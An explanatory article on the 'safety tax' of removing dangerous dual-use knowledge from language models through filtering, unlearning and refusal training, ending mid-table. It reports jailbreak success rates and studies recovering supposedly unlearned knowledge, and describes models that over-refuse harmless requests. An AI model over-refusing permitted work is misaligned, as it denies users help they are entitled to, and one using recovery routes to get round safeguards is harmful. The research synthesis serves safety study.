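# The safety tax: what removing dangerous knowledge costs an AI model, and why developers hesitate to pay

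## What a safety tax is and how it is measured

A safety tax is the useful capability that an AI model loses, or the extra money and time that its developer spends, because of a safety measure. Its size matters most when the measure concerns dual-use knowledge, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. Suppose a developer tests a new language model before release and finds that it can help with steps towards a biological weapon. The developer can try to remove the knowledge, train the model to withhold it, or screen users' questions and the model's answers. Each option carries a safety tax, and part of it falls on people with no bad intentions, because much of what a weapon-maker needs is ordinary science. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) call this the dual-use dilemma in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. The knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge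 needed to make biological weapons, and a developer that cannot give different users different access has to offer the capability to everyone or to no one.

### Where a developer can act

A language model is a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model, which predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). After every batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. Most of what the model can produce about any subject, including viruses, comes from this stage. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples, turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Unless the developer takes special steps, no identifiable part of the weights holds only virology, so nobody can simply delete that knowledge.

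In order of time, the developer has these options:

1. Filter the data: remove the dangerous text before pretraining, so that the model never learns from it.
2. Confine the knowledge: arrange pretraining so that dangerous text changes only a set-aside part of the model, and switch that part off afterwards.
3. Unlearn it: change the weights of the finished model until it no longer has, or no longer shows, the chosen knowledge.
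4. Train refusals: fine-tune the model to decline harmful requests.
5. Screen with classifiers: run a separate model or probe that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones.

Filtering, confinement and unlearning target the knowledge itself, while refusal training and classifiers leave it in the weights and are meant to keep it from reaching the wrong user. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that classifiers are an extra option for developers who keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifier.

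### How the term arose

The older name for the safety tax is "alignment tax", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what people want from it. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a talk that the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019, and says he credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and an AI that is merely competent. The gap is zero in the best case. LessWrong's *alignment tax* page uses "Max Tax" for the worst case, where aligning the system removes all of its performance and the only choice is between an unaligned system and no system. For the cases in between, Christiano suggested either finding the will to accept the tax or doing research to reduce it.

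Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic made an early measurement of the safety tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They gave language models of various sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, a 4,600-word prompt containing fourteen fictional conversations with a well-behaved assistant. They tested how the prompt affected ordinary abilities such as writing short Python functions. The small models typically got worse, while the large ones did about as well with the prompt as without it. This was encouraging, but a prompt doesn't remove anything from a model, so the result has little bearing on how much removing knowledge would weaken a model's other abilities.

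Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, described three kinds of tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do compared with an unaligned version. A development tax is the researchers' time, computing and payments to people who rate answers that alignment requires. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one fit to release. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, OpenAI's first instruction-following model, had added 5–20% to the development cost of GPT-3, the model it was built on. The delay had been about nine months for GPT-3 and had since shrunk to about three. Leike worried about all three taxes mainly because competing companies would be slow to adopt a method with a high tax.

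"Safety tax" has long been a loose synonym for "alignment tax", as the EA Forum's entry on the latter records. In 2025, Huang and colleagues used it more narrowly, for the reasoning ability that models lose in safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces this research back to Askell's work.

### Four costs under one name

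Some of the disagreement about how large the tax is probably comes from people measuring different things.

One possible part of the safety tax is worse performance on unrelated tasks. For example, a model might get worse at French after its developer removes virology. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) calls the absence of such damage "locality" and includes it in its definition of successful unlearning. The paper lists tests of language modelling, instruction following and general knowledge as the usual checks.

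That requirement leaves a gap, because a good deal of knowledge is harmless but related to dangerous knowledge. Immunology, vaccine design and hospital infection control all draw on facts that also appear in dangerous texts. Losing this neighbouring knowledge is a separate harm, and it would probably affect a medical student much more than a novelist. The size of the loss depends on entanglement, the degree to which dangerous and useful knowledge depend on the same facts or are stored in the same weights.

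Over-refusal is a separate problem, in which the model has the knowledge but declines a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Ordinary exams usually don't detect this, because their questions seldom look like requests for help with a crime. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports over-refusal rates separately from lost reasoning ability. Leike classifies over-refusal under performance and gives OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 as an example. OpenAI launched it with cautious restrictions that made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. The effect on the user is the same when a classifier blocks the request.

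The remaining cost is the developer's own money and delay. For computing there is a standard estimate, which *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, uses as its starting point:

C = 6 × P × D

Training a model takes about 6 × P × D arithmetic operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. (One set of training runs took about 8.32 × P × D, mostly because some calculations were repeated to save memory.) A filter takes about 2 operations per parameter per token to read the text. A filtering model one hundredth the size of the main model, reading the entire training set once, would therefore add 2/600 of the training compute, or about 0.3%. This estimate excludes the cost of mistakes and of the staff who define and label what counts as dangerous. A developer who discovers after pretraining that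 the filter removed the wrong things must either accept the result or pay for the pretraining again.

A method can have a low safety tax on one of these measures and a high one on another. For example, a classifier leaves every exam score unchanged but may still block questions from a working virologist.

### Scores before and after

For lost capability the basic formula is a subtraction:

tax = score before the measure − score after it, on tasks that the measure should leave alone

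Sun and colleagues define the tax the same way for reasoning tasks, except that they set it to zero when a model's score rises. Leike would call such a rise a negative tax, and these cases do occur.

Deciding which tasks the safety measure should leave unaffected is harder than doing the subtraction. Researchers do it by drawing up two collections. The forget set is the material the model should lose, and the retain set is the material on which it should stay as good as before. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced WMDP, the usual forget-side test for dangerous knowledge. Its expert-written multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity cover knowledge close to weapons, as a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge itself. The usual test on the retain side is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 school and professional subjects.

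*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which proposes a new unlearning method, has a typical set-up. Its forget set is the collection of papers and documents that accompanies WMDP, and its retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The paper reports accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions and average accuracy on MMLU. Unlearning is meant to lower the WMDP score, so only a drop in MMLU accuracy would count as a tax.

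A safety tax may not show up clearly in an average score. A hypothetical model averages 60% on MMLU, with each of the 57 subjects counting equally. After its developer uses unlearning to remove dangerous biology knowledge, its virology score falls from 55% to 30%. Four neighbouring subjects (college biology, anatomy, medical genetics and clinical knowledge) lose 8 points each, and the other 52 don't change. The total loss is 25 + 4 × 8 = 57 points, which lowers the average across the 57 subjects by 1 point, to 59%. A summary would report a tax of one point, even though the model's virology score is now close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. If only virology had declined, the average would have dropped by less than half a point.

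Whether those 25 points count as a tax depends on what the developer meant to remove. MMLU's virology questions test textbook knowledge, so a developer who wanted to remove only weapons-related material should count the whole drop as damage. Rathi and Radford, however, used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove all of it. A 25-point drop in virology would have counted towards success in their experiment, as would drops in anatomy, clinical knowledge and three other medical subjects. Two studies can therefore report very different taxes for similar losses of knowledge.

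### Measuring the loss in training compute

Many experiments on filtering and confinement use models too small to test with exams. Rathi and Radford found that their models below 1.8 billion parameters did too poorly on multiple-choice questions, even without filtering, for a comparison to be meaningful. Researchers use loss instead, a measure of how badly a model predicts a given text, so lower is better. A filtered model should have high loss on the forget set and the same loss as an unfiltered model on everything else.

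Raw loss is hard to interpret. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that bringing loss down from 10 to 9 takes far less data and computing than bringing it down from 3 to 2. So they convert loss into training compute. They trained unfiltered models of four sizes, from 34 million to 254 million parameters, and fitted a curve of the form

loss = α × C^(−β)

where C is training compute and α and β are constants that the data fix separately for each kind of text. With the curve in hand they take the loss of a filtered model and work backwards: how much compute would an unfiltered model have needed to do this well? If the answer is 95% of what the full unfiltered run used, the filtered model carries a compute penalty of 5%.

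Roland and colleagues report the same quantity as a compute ratio, which they take from the learning curve of a single unfiltered run:

compute ratio = training at which the unfiltered model reaches the altered model's loss ÷ full training of the unfiltered model

An ideal method would have a compute ratio of at least 1 on everything worth keeping and 0 on everything the developer wants removed. Rathi and Radford express the result as a slowdown. A 95% penalty, a compute ratio of 0.05 and a twentyfold slowdown are equivalent. Their largest figure, a 7,000-fold slowdown on medical text, means that an unfiltered model could match the filtered one on that text with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

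These figures can look alarming because a small rise in loss can produce a much larger penalty. If β were 0.05, a loss 1% above the baseline would mean a penalty of about 18%, because 1.01^(−1/0.05) is roughly 0.82. An 18% penalty means that the model is as good at predicting that kind of text as one that stopped training early, not that 18% of its answers get worse. Users may or may not notice the difference.

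The conversion is most useful when researchers apply it to several kinds of text separately. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to keep biology out of it. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. By the compute measure, the model lost about 95% of its biology under either filter. On culture, geography and history, both filtered models beat the unfiltered one, with penalties of −10% (weak) and −15% (strict), because the training budget stayed the same and more of it went on those subjects. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the penalty was 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one, which is unsurprising because the strict filter deleted those articles. Someone who measured only general knowledge would conclude that strict filtering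 improves a model and would miss the heavy tax on neighbouring subjects.

Loss has weaknesses too. It is an average over tokens, so a few badly mispredicted words could raise it even if the model kept most of the knowledge. Shilov and colleagues checked for this and found the damage spread broadly across biology text. High loss can also mean that a model has only suppressed knowledge, which a little training would bring back. Roland and colleagues therefore measure loss on the removed subject before and after fine-tuning the model on 512 passages from that subject.

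### Why exam scores are weak evidence about real work

Larger models can take the exams, but multiple-choice questions test only recognition. The right answer is among the options, and a model can often find it by ruling out the others. A scientist who uses a model at work wants it to produce something, such as a plan for an experiment, a diagnosis of why the last one failed, or a summary of forty papers. A model could get worse at all of this and keep its MMLU score. It could also lose points because retraining disturbed the way it picks an answer letter, even if its knowledge is intact.

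The same doubt applies on the forget side. Barez and colleagues accept simple test scores as a standard way to track progress in unlearning, but consider them unsuitable when safety depends on the result. There are many ways to draw knowledge out of a model, and a low score shows only that the test's own method failed. Other researchers have recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge by altering prompts, analysing the model's internal workings, and fine-tuning on a handful of examples.

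Rathi and Radford added written answers to their tests because one of their methods excludes medical tokens from the loss calculation during training, so a comparison based on loss alone would have favoured it. On two medical licensing and entrance exams, their filtered models scored at about the level of guessing. The written answers to health questions showed a difference between the methods. Filtering individual tokens made correct answers about ten times rarer, while filtering whole documents had a milder effect. Written answers are closer to real use than multiple-choice answers, but these tests still differ from a virologist's daily work, because the questions were ones that consumers type into search engines and another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers.

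## The case that unlearning damages useful knowledge

Unlearning changes the weights of a finished model. The weights that help it answer a question about a dangerous virus also help it answer questions about vaccines, cell biology and English grammar, so changing them to remove the first ability may weaken the others. Barez and colleagues see dual-use subjects such as cybersecurity and biology as a particular problem for unlearning, partly because a model can combine individually harmless facts into a harmful answer. To be sure of preventing that answer, a developer would have to remove some of the harmless facts too.

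In practice, the amount of damage depends partly on the algorithm. Most algorithms combine a forget term, which makes the model worse on the forget set, with a retain term, which penalises changes on the retain set.

### How the main algorithms work

Gradient ascent is the simplest. It reverses ordinary training, adjusting the weights so that each passage in the forget set becomes less probable. It minimises

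GA loss = average over the forget set of log p(y | x; θ)

where x is a prompt, y is the text that follows it, θ stands for the model's weights, and p is the probability that the model assigns to y.

This loss has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of an answer from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 lowers the loss by 4.6, and so does every further hundredfold cut. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability long after the answer has become too improbable to appear. If nobody stops it, training ruins the model's ability to use language along with its knowledge of the subject.

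Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the push fade as the answer becomes less probable. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, write its loss as

NPO loss = −(2/μ) × average over the forget set of log σ(−μ × log r)

Here r is the probability of the answer under the current weights divided by its probability under the original weights. The function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, and μ is a constant that sets how quickly the push fades. Differentiating this loss gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by

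2r^μ ÷ (1 + r^μ)

At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. With μ = 0.1, the value Qian and colleagues used, the multiplier falls slowly. It is still two-thirds when an answer has become a thousand times less probable. It falls to about 2% once the answer is 10^20 times less probable, which for a twenty-token answer means each token has become ten times less probable. NPO is more stable than gradient ascent, but it still works by making particular text improbable, and it can do that without destroying the knowledge behind the text.

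Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activations instead of its answers. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next. RMU minimises

RMU loss = average over forget tokens of ‖M(x_F) − c·u‖² + α × average over retain tokens of ‖M(x_R) − M₀(x_R)‖²

The symbols are:

- x_F and x_R: a token from the forget set and a token from the retain set
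- M(x): the activations of the model under training, at one chosen layer, when it reads token x
- M₀(x): the activations of a frozen copy of the original model at the same layer
- u: a random direction, one unit long, which stays the same throughout training
- c: a constant that sets how far along that direction the activations should go
- α: the weight of the retain term relative to the forget term
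- ‖ ‖²: the squared distance between two lists of numbers

The first term pulls the activations for every forget token towards the same meaningless point, c·u. Later layers then receive nearly the same input whichever pathogen the text is about, and can't produce a sensible answer from it. The second term keeps activations where they were, but only for text that the developer put in the retain set, and a retain set of ordinary encyclopedia articles contains little virology.

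### Why the damage spreads

A single layer shows how a change meant for one subject reaches another. The layer multiplies its input activations h by a table of weights W. One training step on a forget passage with activations h_F changes the table by

ΔW = s × d × h_Fᵀ

where s is the step size, d is the direction in which the step moves the layer's output, and ᵀ turns the column of numbers on its side so that the product is a table. The same table also processes every other passage. For a harmless passage with activations h_R, the output moves by

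ΔW × h_R = s × (h_F · h_R) × d

The dot product h_F · h_R measures how much the two sets of activations overlap. If both have length 1, a passage on vaccine design that overlaps with the forget passage by 0.6 receives 60% as much change as the forget passage, and a recipe that overlaps by 0.05 receives 5% as much. A real model has dozens of layers and unlearning takes many steps, but subjects closer to the target still receive more of the change.

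Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, gives three reasons why harmless and dangerous requests overlap so much. They use the same technical vocabulary. The first half of the model's layers builds general concepts and sentence structure, and the two kinds of request diverge mostly in later layers. Models also store more concepts than they have neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons. Newer evidence weakens this last reason. One of two Anthropic studies from November 2026 found that a single neuron very rarely has two functions, according to a Chinese press report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Unlearning should therefore do less accidental damage to distant subjects, but this is little reassurance for vaccine design, which relies on many of the same facts as virology.

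Unlearning can also make a model refuse questions about related topics. Zhong, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation*, give the example of a model that has unlearned the Harry Potter books and also rejects questions about *Fantastic Beasts*. They say that removing knowledge of biological weapons could also damage a model's knowledge of general biomedical science.

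### The first results on dangerous knowledge

Li and colleagues introduced RMU and the WMDP test together in 2024. On Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, RMU cut accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on its cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%, not far above guessing. Overall MMLU accuracy fell by only one point, from 58.1% to 57.1%, while the older methods they tested lost much more.

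Accuracy fell heavily in the MMLU subjects closest to the targeted knowledge, virology and computer security, and much less in college biology and college computer science. RMU had therefore removed textbook material that a student or a network administrator would want. Li and colleagues acknowledged this lack of precision as a problem for later methods to fix.

Later work looked for losses that standard benchmarks don't cover. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and Fleming (2025) generated test questions both near the unlearned material and further away from it. In the worst case, an unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to 98.7% of the test questions, although the original model could answer them. Because the questions were meant to find failures, that figure doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user would meet one, but it shows that a model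 can have large gaps while its benchmark scores look normal.

Sample answers in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) show what such a gap looks like to a user. One question asks what year the space shuttle Challenger first flew, a fact the unlearned models should have kept. The original 3-billion-parameter Llama model correctly answers 1983. After one unlearning method, it repeats the word "No" without spaces. After another, NPO, it gives a fluent answer with the wrong date and adds that the shuttle was named after a children's novel by Jules Verne. The fluent answer is arguably worse, because a reader can't tell that anything is wrong.

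### Testing safety and usefulness together

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The gains do not make up for the losses*, tested seven unlearning methods on three open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters. Their forget set was 1,400 harmful examples from a public collection. They measured how often each altered model refused harmful requests, resisted ten kinds of jailbreak (prompts that try to get around safety training) and refused harmless requests, and how well it did on twelve tests of ordinary ability. The table gives part of their results for LLaMA-2-Chat-7B. XSTest is a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and MT-Bench scores written answers in a conversation from 1 to 10. The task vector method trains a copy of the model on harmful material, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.

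| Method | Jailbreaks that succeeded (%) | Safe XSTest prompts refused (%) | Average on other ability tests (%) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53.28 | 8.00 | 51.25 | 4.96 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.25 | 98.67 | 47.92 | 2.65 |
| NPO | 39.32 | 54.80 | 50.19 | 4.07 |
| Task vector | 25.64 | 46.00 | 51.40 | 4.17 |
| RMU | 52.61 | 8.00 | 51.19 | 5.06 |

Gradient ascent stopped almost every jailbreak, but the model then refused nearly every safe prompt in XSTest and its conversation score almost halved. Its average on the other tests, which are mostly multiple-choice, fell by just over three points. The task vector method shows even more clearly that these tests can miss such damage, because the model's average rose slightly although it refused 46% of the safe prompts.

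RMU had no measurable tax here and no measurable benefit. The scoring may have understated its benefit, because Zhao and colleagues counted only a proper refusal as a safe response, and RMU tends to replace answers with nonsense. But they also compared the models' internal activations on harmful requests and found that RMU had barely changed them.

A model's score on the retain set, the material that unlearning is meant to preserve, can rise while its other abilities decline. Zhao and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, as the retain set. One of the seven methods, Ethos, raised the TruthfulQA score from 37.78% to 61.35%, while the average over the ability tests fell to 44.47%. If they had checked only the retain set, as some earlier studies did, Ethos would have seemed to improve the model.

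It is less clear how far these results apply to dangerous knowledge. Zhao and colleagues targeted harmful requests in general, not a body of facts such as virology, and they did the work in 2024 on models that are now old. Their analysis suggests that gradient ascent mostly strengthened refusals that LLaMA-2-Chat had already learned. After unlearning, the model treated harmful requests, and many harmless ones, like requests it had always refused. In the two models without that kind of safety training, unlearning brought no comparable gain in safety. Ronchetti found something similar in newer models two years later. Unlearning sharply increased refusals in a model that already refused many dangerous requests, but had almost no effect in one that rarely refused. So part of the damage that researchers attribute to unlearning is probably over-refusal, and the model may still have the knowledge.

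### The leak-resistance benchmark

Qian and colleagues (August 2026) asked whether a model that no longer states a fact directly can still use it. Someone might remove a person's French citizenship from a model and then ask on which continent that person was a citizen. A correct answer suggests that the fact survived. They wrote questions with six logical structures of this kind about facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books, and tried six unlearning methods on models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Their measure of forgetting is

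forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before)

so a fall from 80% to 20% accuracy gives a forget quality of 75%. They also measured how well the forgetting held up when someone tried to bring the knowledge back, and how much of its score the model kept on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

A method called PALU had the highest forget quality, 93.0%, on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the Wikidata facts, and it resisted most attempts at recovery. PALU is a localised form of maximum-entropy unlearning, or MaxEnt, which trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about the forget set. PALU evens out the probabilities of only the most likely next tokens, and only at the start of sensitive answers. Even so, the model kept only 49.9% of its original score on BBH, a reasoning benchmark. With RMU it kept 99.2%, but Qian and colleagues conclude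 that RMU did not effectively remove the target knowledge, much of which was easy to recover. None of the six methods did well on forgetting, resistance to recovery and reasoning together, on any of the three models.

The PALU result calls for some caution. In the same paper's breakdown by question type, PALU's forget quality for that model is 21.0% on direct questions and ranges from −26.0% to 80.6% on the six logical structures. (A negative value means that accuracy rose.) No average of those numbers comes to 93.0%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. RMU's failure is also less uniform than the summary suggests, since it scored 22.0% on direct questions but above 80% on three of the six structures. Losing half the reasoning score is a serious tax in any case, but it is unclear how much forgetting the developer would achieve.

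The breakdown also bears on entanglement, because several methods suppressed a fact in answers to direct questions but left it available through a chain of related facts. An algorithm could close off those chains only by disturbing the related facts, which the model is supposed to keep. Qian and colleagues used general knowledge, but Barez and colleagues fear a similar problem in biology, where a model might work out a dangerous answer from harmless textbook material.

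Unlearning also takes a lot of tuning work. Qian and colleagues found that a learning rate (the size of each training step) that produced effective forgetting in one model could make another collapse. They had to tune every combination of method and model separately, and the suitable learning rates for most methods ranged from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to 6 × 10⁻⁵. Each trial on a small model takes little compute, but a developer of a very large model would have to repeat the search at that size and run the full set of evaluations after each attempt.

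### Methods that try to protect neighbouring knowledge

Defenders of unlearning can reply that all this describes crude algorithms. If damage comes from overlapping activations, an algorithm could make only changes that don't act on the activations of useful text. In the notation above, it would find a ΔW such that ΔW × h_R = 0 for every passage worth keeping. Such changes lie in the null space of the retained activations.

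The method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* collects activations from harmless academic texts as well as Wikipedia articles, and finds the directions in which those activations hardly vary. It then allows changes only along these directions. The paper reports strong forgetting and well-preserved general ability on WMDP and on TOFU, a test that uses invented facts about fictitious authors. But real activations vary at least a little in almost every direction, so an exact zero is seldom available. The method accepts any direction in which the variation is below a threshold γ, which gives the guarantee

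size of the change on retained activations ≤ √γ × size of the weight change

A smaller γ protects the retained text better but leaves fewer directions in which to forget. If the dangerous text used only directions that the useful text also uses, the method couldn't change the dangerous text's activations at all. How much a model can forget without damage to useful knowledge therefore depends on the subject.

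Ronchetti applied the same idea directly to dual-use subjects. The method records activations on 2,076 harmless questions, each paired with a dangerous question on the same topic, and protects the directions that carry 95% of the activations' variation. In the last quarter of the layers, these directions take up about 8% of the dimensions. The method then unlearns by gradient ascent on cybersecurity text, using only the remaining 92%. The table shows the results for this version of the method on four open-weight models of 3 to 4 billion parameters.

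| Model | WMDP cybersecurity, before → after (%) | MMLU, before → after (%) | Harmless questions not refused afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 | 100 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 | 100 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 | 99.8 |

Three of the models lost almost no general knowledge, but they also lost almost no dangerous knowledge. Only Granite lost much of either. Measured from the 25% that guessing would give, it lost about 77% of its cybersecurity score and 73% of its MMLU score. Protecting 99% of the variation instead of 95% brought Granite's MMLU score back up to 43.3%, but also raised its WMDP score to 33.3%. Ronchetti states that the two scores moved together in every configuration where the WMDP score fell substantially.

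The last column is the basis for Ronchetti's claim that the method preserves useful abilities in the same field. It counts a harmless question as a success if the model responds without refusing, even if the response is wrong. Granite passed this test 99.8% of the time after losing 20 points of MMLU accuracy, so the figure is very weak evidence that a security engineer would still get good answers. Ronchetti also compared the method only with the original models and, in one set of tests, with an unprotected version of itself, but not with RMU or NPO. Ronchetti leaves models above 70 billion parameters to future work.

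The method did affect responses to open-ended requests, reducing Qwen3.5-4B's compliance with dangerous questions from 22.5% to 3.9% with no new refusals of their harmless counterparts. That is a good result for a safeguard, since over-refusal is a real problem and the method seems to avoid it. But Ronchetti interprets the method as steering the model towards refusal rather than erasing facts, which makes it more an alternative to refusal training than a way of removing knowledge.

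Another approach is to teach the model which nearby knowledge to keep. Zhong and colleagues have a language model list harmless concepts close to the target and write questions and answers about them, which are added to the training data. They report that this prevents over-refusal in neighbouring subjects on a cybersecurity test, and they attribute the over-refusal partly to the forget and retain data having different formats. The approach is sensible, but it protects only the subjects that somebody thought to include. General computer security is an obvious choice, but obscure parts of microbiology that matter to one laboratory are easier to overlook, and the standard exams wouldn't reveal the omission.

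A large fall in the WMDP score can itself be a sign of collateral damage. *SHRED* (2026) compared WMDP's cybersecurity questions with the documents that researchers use as its forget set, and found that at most 46.1% of the questions had a correct answer sharing a keyword with those documents. Only one of the first five matches reflected a real overlap in knowledge. Five questions is a tiny sample, and the keyword test is rough. Still, if most of the questions cover things that the forget set doesn't teach, a method that lowers the score on the whole test to the level of guessing has disrupted much more than the text it was supposed to unlearn. Granite's results fit that explanation, since Ronchetti used the same collection of cybersecurity documents.

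### When a small tax means that little was removed

Unlearned knowledge often comes back. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a post from 30 November, describes a controlled study in which models appeared to have forgotten information on standard tests but still revealed it when researchers asked differently. The underlying paper, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), tests RMU, NPO and two variants of preference-based unlearning on TOFU's fictitious authors. Under adversarial questioning, the unlearned models revealed the information at average rates of 72.8% to 84.3%. The rate for a model that had unlearned nothing was 87.5%, so unlearning reduced leakage by only 4% to 17% in relative terms.

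Invented biographies are a convenient test because they cannot have appeared in a model's pretraining data, but that also makes them a doubtful stand-in for virology, which appears there in thousands of documents. The other Anthropic study in the report by 新智元 used the WMDP cybersecurity questions. Its researchers examined 23 unlearned models, some of which scored close to chance when they had to choose a letter from A to D. In 14 of the 23, the model still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions it had answered correctly before unlearning. The researchers conclude that most of the methods seem to have hidden the knowledge instead of deleting it.

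In that study, the methods that looked most successful on the ordinary exam appeared to work by disrupting the model's internal calculations whenever it received cybersecurity text of any kind. A network administrator who pastes in a suspicious log file would presumably trigger the same disruption. If so, legitimate users lose the model's help with the subject while the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights. Hiding knowledge is still somewhat useful when the developer controls access to the model, but it is much less useful for an open-weight model, which anyone can retrain.

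A low safety tax may mean that unlearning removed little. RMU in Zhao and colleagues' tests, RMU on Qian and colleagues' Llama model, and Ronchetti's method on three of four models all left general ability nearly intact, but in each case most of the target knowledge or behaviour seems to have survived. A one-point loss on MMLU is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of the target knowledge is gone, which a low WMDP score can't show. The original RMU result has the same problem. Its one-point drop in general knowledge and large drop in virology may be the effect of removing weapons-related knowledge, or only of stopping the model from choosing the right answer on a multiple-choice test.

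The evidence against unlearning has a similar weakness, because when gradient ascent or PALU badly damages a model, some of the damage may come from the method itself and not from the loss of the knowledge. To tell which, researchers would need to compare the unlearned model with one that never read the dangerous text, which data filtering provides. Without that comparison, the studies are stronger evidence about current algorithms than about the effects of losing knowledge. In these tests, on models of up to 32 billion parameters, nobody removed a substantial body of knowledge thoroughly and kept the rest of the model intact.

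## The case that refusal training weakens reasoning

One of the largest safety taxes on record comes from refusal training. In a 2025 experiment, a model lost about half of its average score on mathematics and science tests after ten minutes of refusal training. The result is surprising because refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, so it should disturb a model's other abilities less than unlearning does.

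### How refusal training works

The simplest form of refusal training is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and trains the model to reproduce the refusals. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, so its training examples also include some reasoning. Each training step makes the exact wording of the examples more probable, the reverse of gradient ascent.

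The alternative is reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each request, and a grader, usually another model, scores them. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common version, turns each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score of the response − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a request for help with a burglary. Two are refusals, which score 1, and the other six score 0. Each refusal then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each of the other responses has an advantage of about −0.58. If all eight responses help the burglar, they all score 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that request.

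### Why other skills can suffer

Like unlearning, both forms of refusal training change weights that the model also uses for other work, such as algebra. If the training set contains only refusals, nothing in it corrects any damage to the model's algebra. Researchers call such damage catastrophic forgetting.

The amount of forgetting seems to depend partly on how far training pulls the model away from its own way of writing. A standard measure of that distance is the KL divergence:

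KL = average, over responses y from the original model, of log(p₀(y) ÷ p(y))

Here p₀(y) is the probability of response y under the original model, and p(y) is its probability after training. If the original model chose each of two responses half the time and the trained model chooses them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is about 0.51. If the probabilities haven't changed, it is 0.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that this divergence, measured on the new task, determined how much a model forgot. Reinforcement learning preserved old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning that taught the new task equally well. This is probably because a refusal can be worded in thousands of ways. Reinforcement learning strengthens refusals that the model already writes occasionally, while supervised fine-tuning pushes it towards the wording in the examples, even if that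 wording is very unlike its own. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting under reinforcement learning, but the correlation between divergence and lost performance was only 0.52. That would explain roughly a quarter of the variation, so other factors must matter too.

Safety and reasoning may also conflict directly inside the model. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compared a direction linked to refusing with one linked to reasoning correctly in the activations of two models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. From the middle layers onwards, the directions pointed slightly against each other, with an average cosine of about −0.13. A step towards better reasoning therefore moves the activations back along the safety direction by about 13% of the step's length. The paper is about reasoning training that weakens safety, but the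 geometry is symmetrical, so a step towards refusal should also weaken reasoning slightly. The overlap is too small to explain the loss of half a model's score.

### The early record

The first well-documented losses came from InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model trained on people's preferences between answers grades the output. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter version when the prompt included a few worked examples.

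| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised training only | With RLHF | With RLHF and pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
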